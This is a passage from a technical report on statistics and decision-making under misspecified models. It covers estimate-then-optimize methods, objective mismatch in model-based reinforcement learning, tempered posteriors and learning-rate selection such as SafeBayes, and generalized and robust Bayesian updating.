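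Estimate-then-optimize correctly finds the mean of 100 and orders 333 units, at an expected cost of 592. The best order is 461 units, at a cost of 461. The other two methods are equivalent here because every order is the best one for some value of the mean, and with enough data both find the best order. The integrated method does so by setting the mean to 228. That value works well for this decision but is a very bad estimate of average demand, so the newsvendor should not use it to forecast revenue.

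The expected costs for different amounts of data are as follows.

| Days of data | Estimate-then-optimize | The other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 609 | 1,102 |
| 35 | 597 | 592 |
| 90 | 594 | 518 |
| 1,000 | 592 | about 465 |

With little data, the wrong model is better than no model, because ten days of demand give a fair estimate of the mean, but the largest demand in those days is a poor guide to the 99th percentile. If demand were normal, estimate-then-optimize would also outperform the other methods with more data, because its order would vary less from sample to sample. In large samples, the other methods would have about 14 times its regret.

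Elmachtoub and colleagues prove this reversal for a wide class of problems with smooth costs. If the model contains the truth, the regret of all three methods shrinks to zero like $1/n$. In large samples, estimate-then-optimize does best and sample average approximation worst, and a better method is never more likely than a worse one to exceed any given level of regret. If the model is false, the regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero, while the other two generally approach positive limits, and the limit of estimate-then-optimize is at least as high as that of the integrated method. But sample average approximation is hard to apply when the decision must depend on circumstances, such as an order that changes with the weather, so the choice is then usually between the two methods that use a model.

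### When the model is only slightly wrong

The 2023 result has a gap, because the ranking reverses as soon as the model is wrong by any amount. Nearly every model is a little wrong, so an analyst would need to know how wrong it must be before the ranking changes. Two papers from 2025 address this.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on regret for finite samples. When the model is substantially wrong, the integrated method's regret converges to a lower limit than that of estimate-then-optimize, and it converges faster, at a rate of $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The newsvendor example shows why. At estimate-then-optimize's order of 333 units, ordering one more unit would lower the expected cost by about 2.6. After 100 days, the estimated mean is typically off by about 10 units, which moves the expected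 cost up or down by about 26. The integrated method approaches the order with the lowest expected cost, where small errors hardly change the cost. But when the model is nearly correct, estimate-then-optimize is less likely to produce very large regrets.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the error from the model with the error from limited data. It assumes the model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^\alpha$, where $n$ is the sample size. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, the noise in the data dominates and estimate-then-optimize has the lowest regret. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the model's error dominates and sample average approximation has the lowest regret. At exactly 1/2, the two errors are of similar size and no method is best in every case. Sample average approximation then has the smallest systematic error and the largest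 random error, estimate-then-optimize has the reverse, and the integrated method is in between on both.

The direction of the model's error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues identify errors that barely affect the decision, including any small deviation that a change in the model's own parameters could imitate. In the disaster example, hypothesis B's error about the harmless event is a simple case, since it does not harm the decision. An analyst cannot tell from the KL divergence alone whether an error will affect the decision, and usually doesn't know the error's direction in advance.

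### Other ways to train for the decision

When costs are linear, as when a driver adds up the travel times of roads, the best decision depends only on the expected costs. For such problems, Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed in 2022 a predict-then-optimize method in which predictions should minimize the SPO loss, the extra true cost of acting on the prediction compared with the best decision. Suppose two routes really take 10 and 11 minutes. Predicting 5 and 6 gives a squared error of 50 but leads the driver to the faster route, so the SPO loss is 0. Predicting 10.6 and 10.5 gives a squared error of 0.61 but leads the driver to the slower route, so the SPO loss is 1.

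The SPO loss is hard to minimize because it jumps from 1 to 0 as the prediction for the first route falls below the prediction for the second, and is flat elsewhere. In the flat regions, small changes in a prediction don't show how to improve it, so Elmachtoub and Grigas use a smoother substitute. The advantage of training for the decision also depends on whether the model is wrong. Hu and colleagues found that estimate-then-optimize can converge much faster in linear problems when the model is right.

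*Loss-calibrated inference* applies a similar idea to computation. Analysts often can't compute a posterior exactly, so they use a simpler distribution in its place. This method chooses that distribution based on how good the resulting decisions are. It still treats the exact posterior as the standard, so it would not correct the preference for A in the disaster example.

Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, instead adjust the learning rate, the exponent on the likelihood. They estimate the effects of policies such as California's tobacco control programme. For each candidate learning rate, they compute the posterior and score its estimate of the effect by adding the squared error of the posterior mean to a penalty for credible intervals that are too wide or miss the effect. They use the learning rate with the lowest score. In a normal model that contains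 the truth, the expected score is lowest at a learning rate of 1, which is ordinary Bayes. In three applications, they report more accurate estimates and better measures of uncertainty than a leading alternative. But a lower learning rate only slows the accumulation of evidence, so in the disaster example it would delay the preference for A without reversing it. An analyst can also replace the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with the loss that matters for the decision, which changes the hypothesis that the posterior favours.

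### Agents that plan with learned predictions

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to its actions, then uses the predictions to choose actions that earn a high reward. Researchers call the trained predictor a dynamics model. In this report's terms, it is a single hypothesis. They usually train it to maximize the likelihood of one-step predictions.

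Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the resulting problem *objective mismatch* and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot run. They trained 1,000 predictors for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared the likelihood each predictor achieved with the reward an agent earned by using it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert performance, but they found no clear trend on data that represented the whole range of possible situations.

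They also searched for a predictor that was accurate but led to poor decisions. They started with one that earned a reward of 176 on the pole task and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward while heavily penalizing any fall in likelihood. The reward dropped to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. Such predictors can therefore be close to ones that lead to good decisions, but a deliberate search does not show how often ordinary training would produce them.

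Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to situations near those an expert encounters. The agent then learned the pole task from less data, although its results varied more with larger data sets. This method requires knowing the best behaviour in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to learn.

Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers that propose other remedies and sorted them into four groups. One group corrects for differences between the training data and the situations the agent will meet. Another treats learning to predict and choosing actions as one inference problem, and a third trains the predictor through the planning procedure, so that prediction and planning serve the same objective. The largest group requires only that the predictor give states and actions the same values as the true environment would, and allows it to be wrong about everything else.

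Wei and colleagues also report a Bayesian argument for ordinary one-step prediction. In theory, learning to predict one step ahead gives an agent all the information it needs if the agent plans with its full uncertainty about the environment, but such planning is generally too hard to compute. The argument also requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and they note that in complex environments the error may not reach zero even with infinite data.

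The problem is more serious when the environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable for a single fixed task, because the predictor then needs to be accurate only in situations that the agent's current behaviour produces. After a sudden change, the agent depends on predictions for situations its training data may not cover. Small one-step prediction errors also accumulate when the agent plans many steps ahead.

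## Tempered posteriors and the choice of learning rate

A *tempered posterior* comes from Bayes' rule when the analyst raises the likelihood to a power $w$ before multiplying it by the prior:

$$P_w(h\mid D)=\frac{P(h)\,P(D\mid h)^{w}}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,P(D\mid h_j)^{w}}.$$

Statisticians also call the tempered posterior a power or fractional posterior, and they call $w$ the *learning rate*. With $w=1$ the formula is ordinary Bayes, and with $w=0$ the posterior stays equal to the prior. A value in between makes each observation count as a fraction of an observation. At $w=0.1$, for example, 100 tosses of a coin weigh as much against the prior as 10 tosses with the same proportion of heads.

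### What a fixed learning rate changes

In the earlier example of a fair coin and the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7, ordinary Bayes typically gives odds of about 800 to 1 for 0.4, the KL-closest hypothesis, after 100 tosses. With $w=0.1$ the typical odds are about 2 to 1. After 1,000 tosses they reach about 800 to 1, and they keep growing. A fixed learning rate multiplies every log score by the same number, so the hypothesis with the lowest expected log score stays the same, and the posterior still concentrates on it, but more slowly.

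With equal priors, tempering also doesn't change which hypothesis is ahead in a given sample. The worse hypothesis, 0.7, still leads in about 14% of samples of 100 tosses, but by a smaller margin. The prior also influences the result for longer. If it favours 0.7 by 1,000 to 1, offsetting it takes about 1,030 tosses on average instead of 103.

When two hypotheses fit equally well, tempering delays overconfidence but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, ordinary Bayes gives one of them a posterior above 0.99 in 73% of samples, because this takes a surplus of only 12 heads or tails. With $w=0.1$ it takes a surplus of 114, which occurs in about one sample in 3,000. After a million tosses, however, the tempered posterior for one of the hypotheses is above 0.99 in 91% of samples.

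### Why a lower rate can restore concentration

On an infinite list of hypotheses, ordinary Bayes may never reach the closest one, and there a fixed rate below 1 can change the outcome. Let $h^*$ be the closest hypothesis, and suppose that the prior gives it a positive probability. Let $F$ be a set of worse hypotheses. Dropping everything except $h^*$ from the denominator of the tempered posterior gives

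$$P_w(F\mid D)\;\le\;\frac{1}{P(h^*)}\sum_{h\in F}P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{h(x_i)}{h^*(x_i)}\right)^{w}.$$

If the average of $(h/h^*)^w$ over the true distribution is at most $e^{-\delta}$ for every $h$ in $F$, the expected value of the right-hand side is at most $e^{-\delta n}/P(h^*)$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, however many hypotheses $F$ contains. The argument fails for a false model with $w=1$ because the average can exceed one. For the coin hypotheses 0.7 and 0.4 it does, and the average is below one only when $w$ is below about 0.34.

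In Grünwald and Langford's classification problem, the lucky classifier had a higher posterior probability than the best one after 1,000 examples because its prior penalty of 618 bits was smaller than the best classifier's log loss of 722 bits. A learning rate of 0.3 reduces that loss to 217 bits, so the best classifier then has the higher posterior probability. The average of $(h/h^*)^{0.3}$ is at most 0.991 for every bad classifier, whatever error rate a hypothesis assigns to it, so the total posterior probability of the bad classifiers goes to zero.

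The reason this works has an elegant interpretation, described by Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. Replace each hypothesis $h$ by the fictional distribution

$$p(x)\left(\frac{h(x)}{h^*(x)}\right)^{w},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution. The fictional version of $h^*$ is $p$ itself, so the fictional model contains the truth. Ordinary Bayes on the fictional model gives exactly the tempered posterior on the real one, because $p(x)$ cancels. The construction requires that the fictional probabilities add up to no more than one. For the hypothesis 0.7 and $w=0.2$, they are 0.559 for heads and 0.435 for tails, and one can assign the missing 0.006 to an outcome that never happens. At $w=1$ they add up to 1.125, and the construction breaks down.

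When the model contains the true distribution $p$, the average of $(h/p)^w$ under $p$ is below one for every other distribution $h$ in the model and every learning rate $w$ between 0 and 1. Consistency proofs are therefore easier for any $w$ below 1 and need no limit on the model's complexity. When the model is false, the threshold that $w$ must stay below depends on the unknown true distribution, so an analyst has to estimate a suitable rate from the data.

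### SafeBayes

Peter Grünwald proposed the SafeBayes algorithm for this purpose in 2012. Grünwald and van Ommen tested it on the regression data with noise-free points that defeated ordinary Bayes. It works as follows:

1. List candidate learning rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values from 1 down to $2^{-8}$, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For one candidate $w$, compute the tempered posterior from the first $i-1$ observations.
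3. Compute the log score of each hypothesis on observation $i$, and average these scores over that posterior.
4. Repeat for every $i$ and add up the averages.
5. Do the same for the other candidates, and choose the one with the lowest total. If several tie, take the largest.

With 100 observations this takes 2,500 posteriors, which is cheap only when a formula gives each one.

Step 3 gives the expected penalty for forecasting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. The usual Bayesian method instead averages the hypotheses' probabilities and scores the average. Suppose a coin is fair and the posterior is split evenly between a 0.2 and a 0.8 probability of heads. The averaged forecast is 0.5 and has a log score of 0.69 per toss, while a randomly drawn hypothesis has an expected log score of 0.92. The two scores agree when the hypotheses with most of the posterior probability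 make the same forecasts.

A hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior cannot have a lower (better) expected log score than the KL-closest hypothesis in the model, although a mixture of hypotheses can. If the random draw's expected score is close to that of the KL-closest hypothesis, most of the posterior probability must be on hypotheses that are nearly as good.

An obvious alternative is the Bayesian one of choosing the $w$ that gives the data the highest probability. This is equivalent to choosing the $w$ with the best total log score for the mixture forecasts. On Grünwald and van Ommen's data, it tends to select a rate close to 1, where those scores are misleadingly good. In a version with all 50 variables always included, lowering $w$ has the same effect on the estimated weights as shrinking the prior variance by the same factor. Statisticians often set this variance by maximizing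 the probability of the data, a method called empirical Bayes. Empirical Bayes performed best of all when the model was correct but failed when the model was wrong. Choosing $w$ by cross-validation, which scores predictions on left-out observations, worked with squared error but did very badly with the log score.

SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 in the polynomial example with 100 observations. The resulting curve was nearly flat, as it should be, and about as good as the one ordinary Bayes learned from only the points away from zero. SafeBayes also chose a rate close to 0.4 in most runs of the experiment with 50 candidate variables. The gap between the scores of random draws and those of a suitably tempered mixture rose sharply at a rate of about 0.5.

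With a correct model, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when both averaged over models of different sizes. When the model included all 50 variables, SafeBayes did better, which surprised Grünwald and van Ommen. They traced this to a prior under which weights much larger than the true ones were likely. When they drew the true weights from the prior, ordinary Bayes was at least as good as any other method. SafeBayes then usually chose a learning rate of 1/2 or 1/4, and the loss in accuracy was small.

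A variant of the algorithm scores the hypothesis at the posterior mean instead of a random draw. It usually had a lower squared error but overestimated its errors, while the original judged them more accurately. Grünwald proved in 2012 that the posterior at the selected rate, averaged over all sample sizes so far, concentrates on the closest hypothesis. The theorem assumes an upper limit on the ratio of the probabilities that any two hypotheses assign to the same outcome. Normal distributions violate this assumption, so the theorem does not cover all of the experiments.

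### Rules that match information or coverage

Other rules choose the learning rate $w$ to give credible intervals the right width. With one parameter, the tempered posterior has the right width in large samples when $w=V/K$, where $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence and $K$ is the average squared score, as in the sandwich covariance. For the normal model with standard deviation 1 and data with standard deviation 3, this gives the rate of 1/9 found earlier.

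Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three such rules:

- *Matching information gain* (Holmes and Walker, 2017) measures how much an observation changes the slope of the log posterior, squares this change and averages it over the prior. The rule chooses $w$ so that the expected gain from a real observation equals the gain that ordinary Bayes would expect if the best-fitting hypothesis were true.
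- *Bootstrap matching* (Lyddon, Holmes and Walker, 2019) matches the tempered posterior to the spread of estimates obtained by randomly reweighting the data. In large samples this leads to a formula in $V$ and $K$, which reduces to $V/K$ for one parameter.
- *Coverage calibration* (Syring and Martin, 2019) draws new data sets from the real one with replacement and computes a 95% credible region for each. It counts how many contain the estimate from the original data. If fewer than 95% do, it lowers $w$, and if more do, it raises $w$.

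In the normal example, bootstrap matching and coverage calibration target a learning rate of 1/9. The information-gain rule gives at least 1/3, because the gain grows with the square of $w$ and so the rule takes a square root. The 95% interval then covers the true mean at most 74% of the time. Wu and Martin found the same pattern in simulations of this model. All four rules did well under mild misspecification, but as it became more severe, coverage fell for SafeBayes and the information-gain rule and stayed near 95% for the other two.

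The ranking changed in a regression with four weights. The model assumed constant error variance, but the true standard deviation of the errors was 0.01, 0.1 or 1, depending on one of the inputs. The results for this setting, the most severe, over 1,000 simulated data sets each, were as follows.

| Rule | Average learning rate, 100 observations | Coverage of the 95% region, 100 observations | Coverage, 400 observations |
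|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 84% |
| Information gain | 0.94 | 80% | 81% |
| Bootstrap matching | 2.45 | 38% | 69% |
| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 95% |

Bootstrap matching did poorly partly because a single learning rate may not suit every parameter. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1, and their average squared scores are 1/4 and 4. The first then needs a rate of 4 and the second a rate of 1/4. The bootstrap formula averages these to 2.125, at which the second parameter's 95% interval covers only 50% of the time. Small samples also contributed to the error, since Wu and Martin found the estimated rate closer to 1 in larger samples.

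No rule worked when the model led to the wrong value. In another of Wu and Martin's tests, the analyst uses a logistic regression with the wrong shape to estimate the smallest drop in blood pressure at which patients feel that a treatment helped. Under the most severe misspecification, all four rules had coverage of 73% to 75% with 100 patients and 23% to 29% with 400, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around a wrong threshold. Lowering $w$ can widen an interval but hardly moves its centre.

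Coverage calibration did best overall, as expected, since the comparison measured coverage and no other rule was designed for it. However, it has no general proof of validity and requires computing many posteriors. SafeBayes addresses a different problem, so its lower coverage does not show that its predictions are poor.

### When predictions say little about the rate

The learning rate may hardly matter to an analyst who cares only about prediction. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, reports that McLatchie, Fong and colleagues established in 2024 that tempering does not affect posterior predictions in large samples. For a normal model with standard deviation 1 and a flat prior on the mean, the variance of the forecast after $n$ observations at learning rate $w$ is $1+1/(nw)$. With 100 observations it is 1.01 at $w=1$ and 1.1 at $w=0.1$. With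 10,000 observations it is 1.0001 and 1.001. Predictive scores then contain almost no information about the rate, even though the credible interval for the mean is still 3.2 times wider at $w=0.1$. The rate did make a large difference to predictions in the SafeBayes experiments, but the posterior there had not yet settled, so the results do not conflict.

Zafar and Nicholls proposed a rule in 2024 that runs a posterior predictive check at each candidate learning rate $w$ and takes the smallest rate at which the p-value is at least 0.10. The check compares the log-likelihood of the real data at the posterior mean with the log-likelihood of simulated data at the parameter value that generated them. Le proves that in a linear regression with normal errors, known variance and a flat prior, the p-value is the same for every $w$, because the posterior mean is the same at every rate and the distribution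 of the simulated data's log-likelihood does not depend on the parameter value.

In the normal example with true standard deviation 3, the p-value is close to zero at every candidate rate, so the rule rejects them all, including the 1/9 that would correct the interval for the mean. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, every candidate passes and the rule returns the smallest, although an interval of the right width would need a rate of 4.

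When the variance is unknown and has the standard uninformative prior, the p-value depends only on the learning rate $w$, the number of observations and the number of weights. The analyst could therefore compute the selected rate before collecting any data. It is usually the smallest candidate. With 80 observations and three weights, the rule selected 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those at $w=1$.

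The exact result holds for normal errors and flat or uninformative priors. It does not establish how the rule behaves in the complex model of changing word meanings on which Zafar and Nicholls tested it. Le recommends checking in advance whether the p-value can fall below 0.10 at any candidate rate and, if it cannot, using held-out data or coverage calibration.

### Cheaper calibration

Two methods from 2026 aim for intervals of the right width without computing thousands of posteriors. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, compares the large-sample shape of the tempered posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich covariance, and chooses the rate that makes the slopes of their log densities agree best. In the simplest version, this rate is the sum of the parameters' curvatures divided by the sum of their average squared scores. It is never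 larger than the bootstrap-matching rate, and with one parameter the two are equal. In the example with two parameters, it is 0.47 instead of 2.125, which raises the coverage for the second parameter from 50% to 85% but makes the first parameter's interval far too wide.

Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, instead sets the rate for one quantity that the analyst names in advance. The method needs two posteriors:

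1. Compute a posterior at a trial rate, and note the variance $U$ of the quantity.
2. For each observation, compute the posterior covariance between the quantity and the log score on that observation. This measures how far the posterior mean would move if the observation had slightly more weight.
3. Combine these covariances into an estimate $W$ of how much the posterior mean varies from sample to sample.
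4. Multiply the trial rate by $U/W$, and compute the final posterior at the new rate.

In the normal example with 100 observations and a trial rate of 1, $U$ is 0.01 and $W$ is about 0.09, so one step gives a rate of about 1/9. In Tanaka's simulations, coverage was generally near 95% but remained too low in some small-sample quantile regressions. The intervals were about as long as those from coverage calibration, which needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posteriors, depending on the setting. Repeating the update sometimes helped in small samples, but more rounds did not always improve coverage. An analyst who wants intervals for several quantities may need a different rate for each.

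Tamano and Tomo's rescaling method avoids having to choose a learning rate. They prove that, after rescaling and recentring, the posterior draws approach the same distribution at every learning rate within a fixed range above zero. In a regression on grouped observations, the coverage and width of the corrected intervals stayed stable over several orders of magnitude of $w$, while the uncorrected intervals varied widely. The proof requires a fixed number of parameters and a posterior that concentrates on a single value, so it does not apply when the ordinary Bayes posterior fails to concentrate.

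## Updating on a loss in place of a likelihood

Lowering the learning rate weakens the evidence but doesn't change which hypothesis has the best expected log score. To make the posterior concentrate on a different hypothesis, the analyst has to replace the log score. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a probability, but it has an equivalent form that trades off the log score against a second quantity, and in that form the log score can be replaced. The earlier test that compares two posteriors is based on this form.

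### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

Let $P$ be the prior, $L(h)$ the total log score of hypothesis $h$ on the data, and $Q$ any distribution of belief over the hypotheses. The posterior is the $Q$ that minimizes

$$E_Q[L(h)] + D(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The expected log score is low when $Q$ favours hypotheses that predicted the data well, and the KL divergence is low when $Q$ stays close to the prior. In the first section's example, ten tosses gave six heads, and the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 had equal priors. Three possible choices of $Q$ compare as follows.

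| Belief in 0.4 and 0.6 | Expected log score | Divergence from the prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 (the prior) | 7.136 | 0 | 7.136 |
| 0 and 1 | 6.730 | 0.693 | 7.423 |
| 0.31 and 0.69 (the posterior) | 6.980 | 0.076 | 7.056 |

To see why the posterior always wins, write the sum as a single average:

$$E_Q\!\left[\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)\,e^{-L(h)}}\right] = D\big(Q\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid D)\big)-\log Z.$$

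Here $Z$ is the sum of $P(h)e^{-L(h)}$ over all hypotheses, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. $Z$ doesn't depend on $Q$, so the total is lowest when $Q$ equals the posterior. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, credit this result to Csiszár, to Donsker and Varadhan, and to Zellner, who found it independently between 1975 and 1988. The result holds even if every hypothesis is false.

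### Any loss in place of the log score

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, put an arbitrary loss $\ell(h,x)$ where the log score was. The minimizer is then

$$P_\ell(h\mid D)=\frac{P(h)\,e^{-w\sum_i \ell(h,x_i)}}{\sum_j P(h_j)\,e^{-w\sum_i \ell(h_j,x_i)}},$$

where $w$ is the learning rate. Statisticians call this a *generalized posterior* or Gibbs posterior. The log score with $w=1$ gives ordinary Bayes. The candidates $h$ no longer have to be probability distributions, and can simply be possible values of a quantity such as a median. The posterior then expresses belief about which candidate has the lowest expected loss, a question that has an answer even when the model is false.

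Bissiri and colleagues used this method to look for genetic markers linked to survival in 918 colon cancer patients. A full Bayesian analysis would need a model of how the baseline risk of death changes over time, which did not interest them. They instead used a loss that depends only on the order of the deaths, and found strong evidence for a marker in one region of the chromosome.

### The argument from coherence

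Bissiri and colleagues argue that no other way of updating on a loss is rational. Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, state the premises most plainly:

1. The new beliefs depend only on the prior and the losses, by one rule that works for any set of candidates.
2. Updating on two pieces of information together gives the same result as updating on one and then the other. This is *coherence*.
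3. Ruling out some candidates before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
4. Raising the losses of some candidates, and leaving the rest alone, lowers the total probability of those candidates.
5. If every candidate has the same loss, beliefs don't change.

Consider three candidates A, B and C, where B and C have equal losses. We can update each pair separately by premise 3, and the odds between B and C stay the same by premise 5. The odds of A against C are always the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. This can hold for every prior only if the update multiplies the odds of A by a factor $g(d)$ that depends on the loss difference $d$ alone. Coherence then requires $g(d+e)=g(d)\,g(e)$, and premise 4 requires $g$ to decrease. The only such functions are $g(d)=e^{-wd}$ with $w$ positive, which is the formula above. The proof covers finite sets and extends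 easily to a countable list, but a continuum would need more work.

Coherence rules out some natural-looking alternatives, such as updating on the average loss instead of the total. Suppose a coin lands heads twice, and the loss is log loss. Updating on both tosses at once multiplies the odds that the chance of heads is 0.6 rather than 0.4 by 1.5, but updating after each toss multiplies them by 1.5 twice, for a total of 2.25.

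The same argument applies to information that has no likelihood. In Bissiri and Walker's example, it starts to rain before a horse race. Bayes' rule would require, for each horse, the probability of rain given that it wins, but a bookmaker can instead assign a higher loss to the horses that run badly on wet ground.

Several of the premises can be disputed. Knoblauch and colleagues treat the loss, the penalty for moving away from the prior, and the set of allowed distributions as three separate choices. Bissiri and colleagues showed that coherence requires the penalty to be the KL divergence, so using any other penalty breaks coherence. Re-estimating the learning rate as data arrive also breaks it, because the earlier posterior used a different rate.

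A more practical difficulty is that the premises do not determine the learning rate $w$. Probabilities must add up to one, but a loss has no natural scale, and as Jewson notes, multiplying it by a constant changes the width of the posterior without changing its target. Bissiri and colleagues grouped sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. One calibration gave a learning rate of 0.0036 and a slightly stricter one gave 0.0012. They call the rate quite stable, but with equal priors, odds of 1,000 to 1 at the higher rate are only 10 to 1 at the lower. The difference matters because, according to *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018), the analyst must be prepared to bet at the posterior odds. Jewson says that the method does not guarantee that these odds mean anything.

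### An example in which the target moves

Suppose a sensor gives 100 readings, of which 95 are spread around 0 like a sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and five are near 20. The model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, with a flat prior on the mean. If the proportions in the sample are the true ones, the KL-closest mean is 1. The ordinary posterior is centred on 1, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.20, and favours a mean of 1 over a mean of 0 by odds of about $5\times10^{21}$ to 1.

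If the loss is the absolute error $|\theta-x|$, with $w=1$, moving $\theta$ from 0 to 1 reduces the loss by 1 for each of the five far readings but adds about 35 in total for the other 95, so the odds are about $10^{13}$ to 1 in favour of 0 over 1. The posterior centres on the median of the readings, about 0.07, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.29. If the five readings had been near 200, the ordinary posterior would have centred on 10, but the absolute-error posterior would not have moved.

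The calculation is the same as for the Laplace errors in an earlier section, but the analyst no longer has to claim that the errors follow a Laplace distribution. The interval is reliable only if $w$ is well chosen. For example, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every absolute error by 100, so if $w$ stays at 1, the interval's physical length shrinks roughly tenfold.

Some losses correspond to no probability distribution. Tukey's loss, for example, is nearly quadratic for small errors and constant beyond a chosen distance, so $e^{-\ell}$ levels off above zero and its integral is infinite. Before generalized posteriors, Bayesians usually handled outliers by choosing a model with heavier tails, such as Student's *t*. Jewson cites Gagnon and Hayashi (2023), who found cases where even those tails are not heavy enough to remove the influence of outliers.

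### Robust divergences and their price

An analyst who wants to keep a full probability model can instead replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the truth. *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria* recommends this, on the grounds that a model known to be wrong can still be the analyst's best guess. Hellinger and total variation distance require an estimate of the true density, which is feasible only for data with a few dimensions. Divergences that reduce to a loss for each observation, as KL divergence reduces to the log score, are easier to use.

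The *beta divergence* uses the loss

$$-\frac{1}{\beta-1}\,h(x)^{\beta-1}+\frac1\beta\int h(z)^{\beta}\,dz,\qquad \beta>1,$$

where $h(x)$ is the density that the hypothesis gives to $x$. As $\beta$ approaches 1 it becomes the log score, up to a constant. Unlike the log score, this loss has an upper limit. In the sensor model, a reading $z$ standard deviations from the mean pulls on the estimate with a weight of $e^{-(\beta-1)z^2/2}$, where the log score would give it a weight of 1. With $\beta=1.5$, the readings near 20 have a weight of about $e^{-100}$.

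The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the observations with data simulated from the hypothesis, using a kernel $k$ that measures how similar two values are. Apart from a constant, its loss is

$$E\,k(X,X')-2E\,k(X,x),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the hypothesis. A bounded kernel limits the influence of any single observation. Because the method needs only simulations, it works for scientific simulators whose likelihood nobody can compute, at the cost of running the simulator for each candidate.

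The *Hyvärinen score* uses only the slope and curvature of the log density:

$$2\,\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\log h(x)+\left(\frac{d}{dx}\log h(x)\right)^{2}.$$

A constant factor in $h$ drops out of the Hyvärinen score, so the analyst can use densities known only up to a constant, and even losses like Tukey's that correspond to no probability distribution. The score does not by itself protect against outliers. In the sensor model it equals $(x-\theta)^2-2$, and minimizing it over the data again gives the sample mean.

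The table below gives each loss's large-sample target in the sensor example and in a version where the five stray readings are near 4. The last column gives how much extra data each loss needs to match the log score's precision if the model is right and there are no stray readings.

| Loss | Target, strays near 20 | Target, strays near 4 | Extra data if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score or Hyvärinen score | 1.00 | 0.20 | none |
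| Absolute error | 0.07 | 0.07 | 57% |
| Beta divergence, $\beta=1.1$ | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1% |
| Beta divergence, $\beta=1.5$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 19% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 19% |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | under 0.1% |

A loss can discount distant stray readings with little effect on genuine ones, but a loss that discounts a nearby stray, such as one at 4, also discounts genuine readings. At $\beta=1.5$, a genuine reading two standard deviations out has only 37% of its usual weight. The analyst's choice of $\beta$ or the kernel width determines how unusual a reading must be before it stops counting.

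### Scoring the whole mixture

In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) argue that robust losses guard mainly against outliers and fail when the model is wrong in a more complicated way. In one of their regressions, a coefficient is +2 or −2 at random for each observation. No single value describes the data, so a posterior that concentrates on one will be misleading whatever loss is used.

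Their alternative is the predictively oriented posterior, which Liu and colleagues used to test for misspecification. In its general form, for any proper score $S$, it is the $Q$ that minimizes

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(P_Q,x_i)+D(Q\,\|\,P),$$

where $P_Q$ is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by $Q$, and $\lambda$ is a learning rate. In the sensor example, 95% of the weight on a mean of 0 and 5% on a mean of 20 gives an average log score of about 1.6 per reading. The best single hypothesis, with a mean of 1, scores about 10.9. The weights approximate the share of the data that each hypothesis explains best, so they stay spread out however many readings arrive.

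McLatchie and colleagues compare this with how physicists treat the Hubble tension, a conflict between the universe's expansion rate as predicted by the standard cosmological model and the rate astronomers measure. More of the same data does not make physicists more confident in the best-fitting version of the model.

They prove that if some mixture of the hypotheses forecasts better than any single one, this posterior forecasts strictly better in large samples than a generalized posterior with the same score. If a mixture matches the truth exactly, the forecasts converge to the truth. When the model contains the truth, any disadvantage it has in forecasting shrinks at a rate of about $\log n/\sqrt n$. In the regression with the random coefficient, the new posterior recovered both values and forecast new data better than the generalized posterior. It also did better when they added heavy-tailed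 noise that no mixture of the hypotheses could reproduce exactly.

A 5% weight on a mean of 20 now indicates that about 5% of readings come from a distribution with that mean, whereas in a usual posterior it would indicate a 5% chance that the quantity behind the readings is 20. The method is therefore better suited to forecasting readings than to estimating one underlying value. It also violates coherence, since there is no simple rule for updating the old posterior on a new observation, and the posterior has no explicit formula even for simple models.

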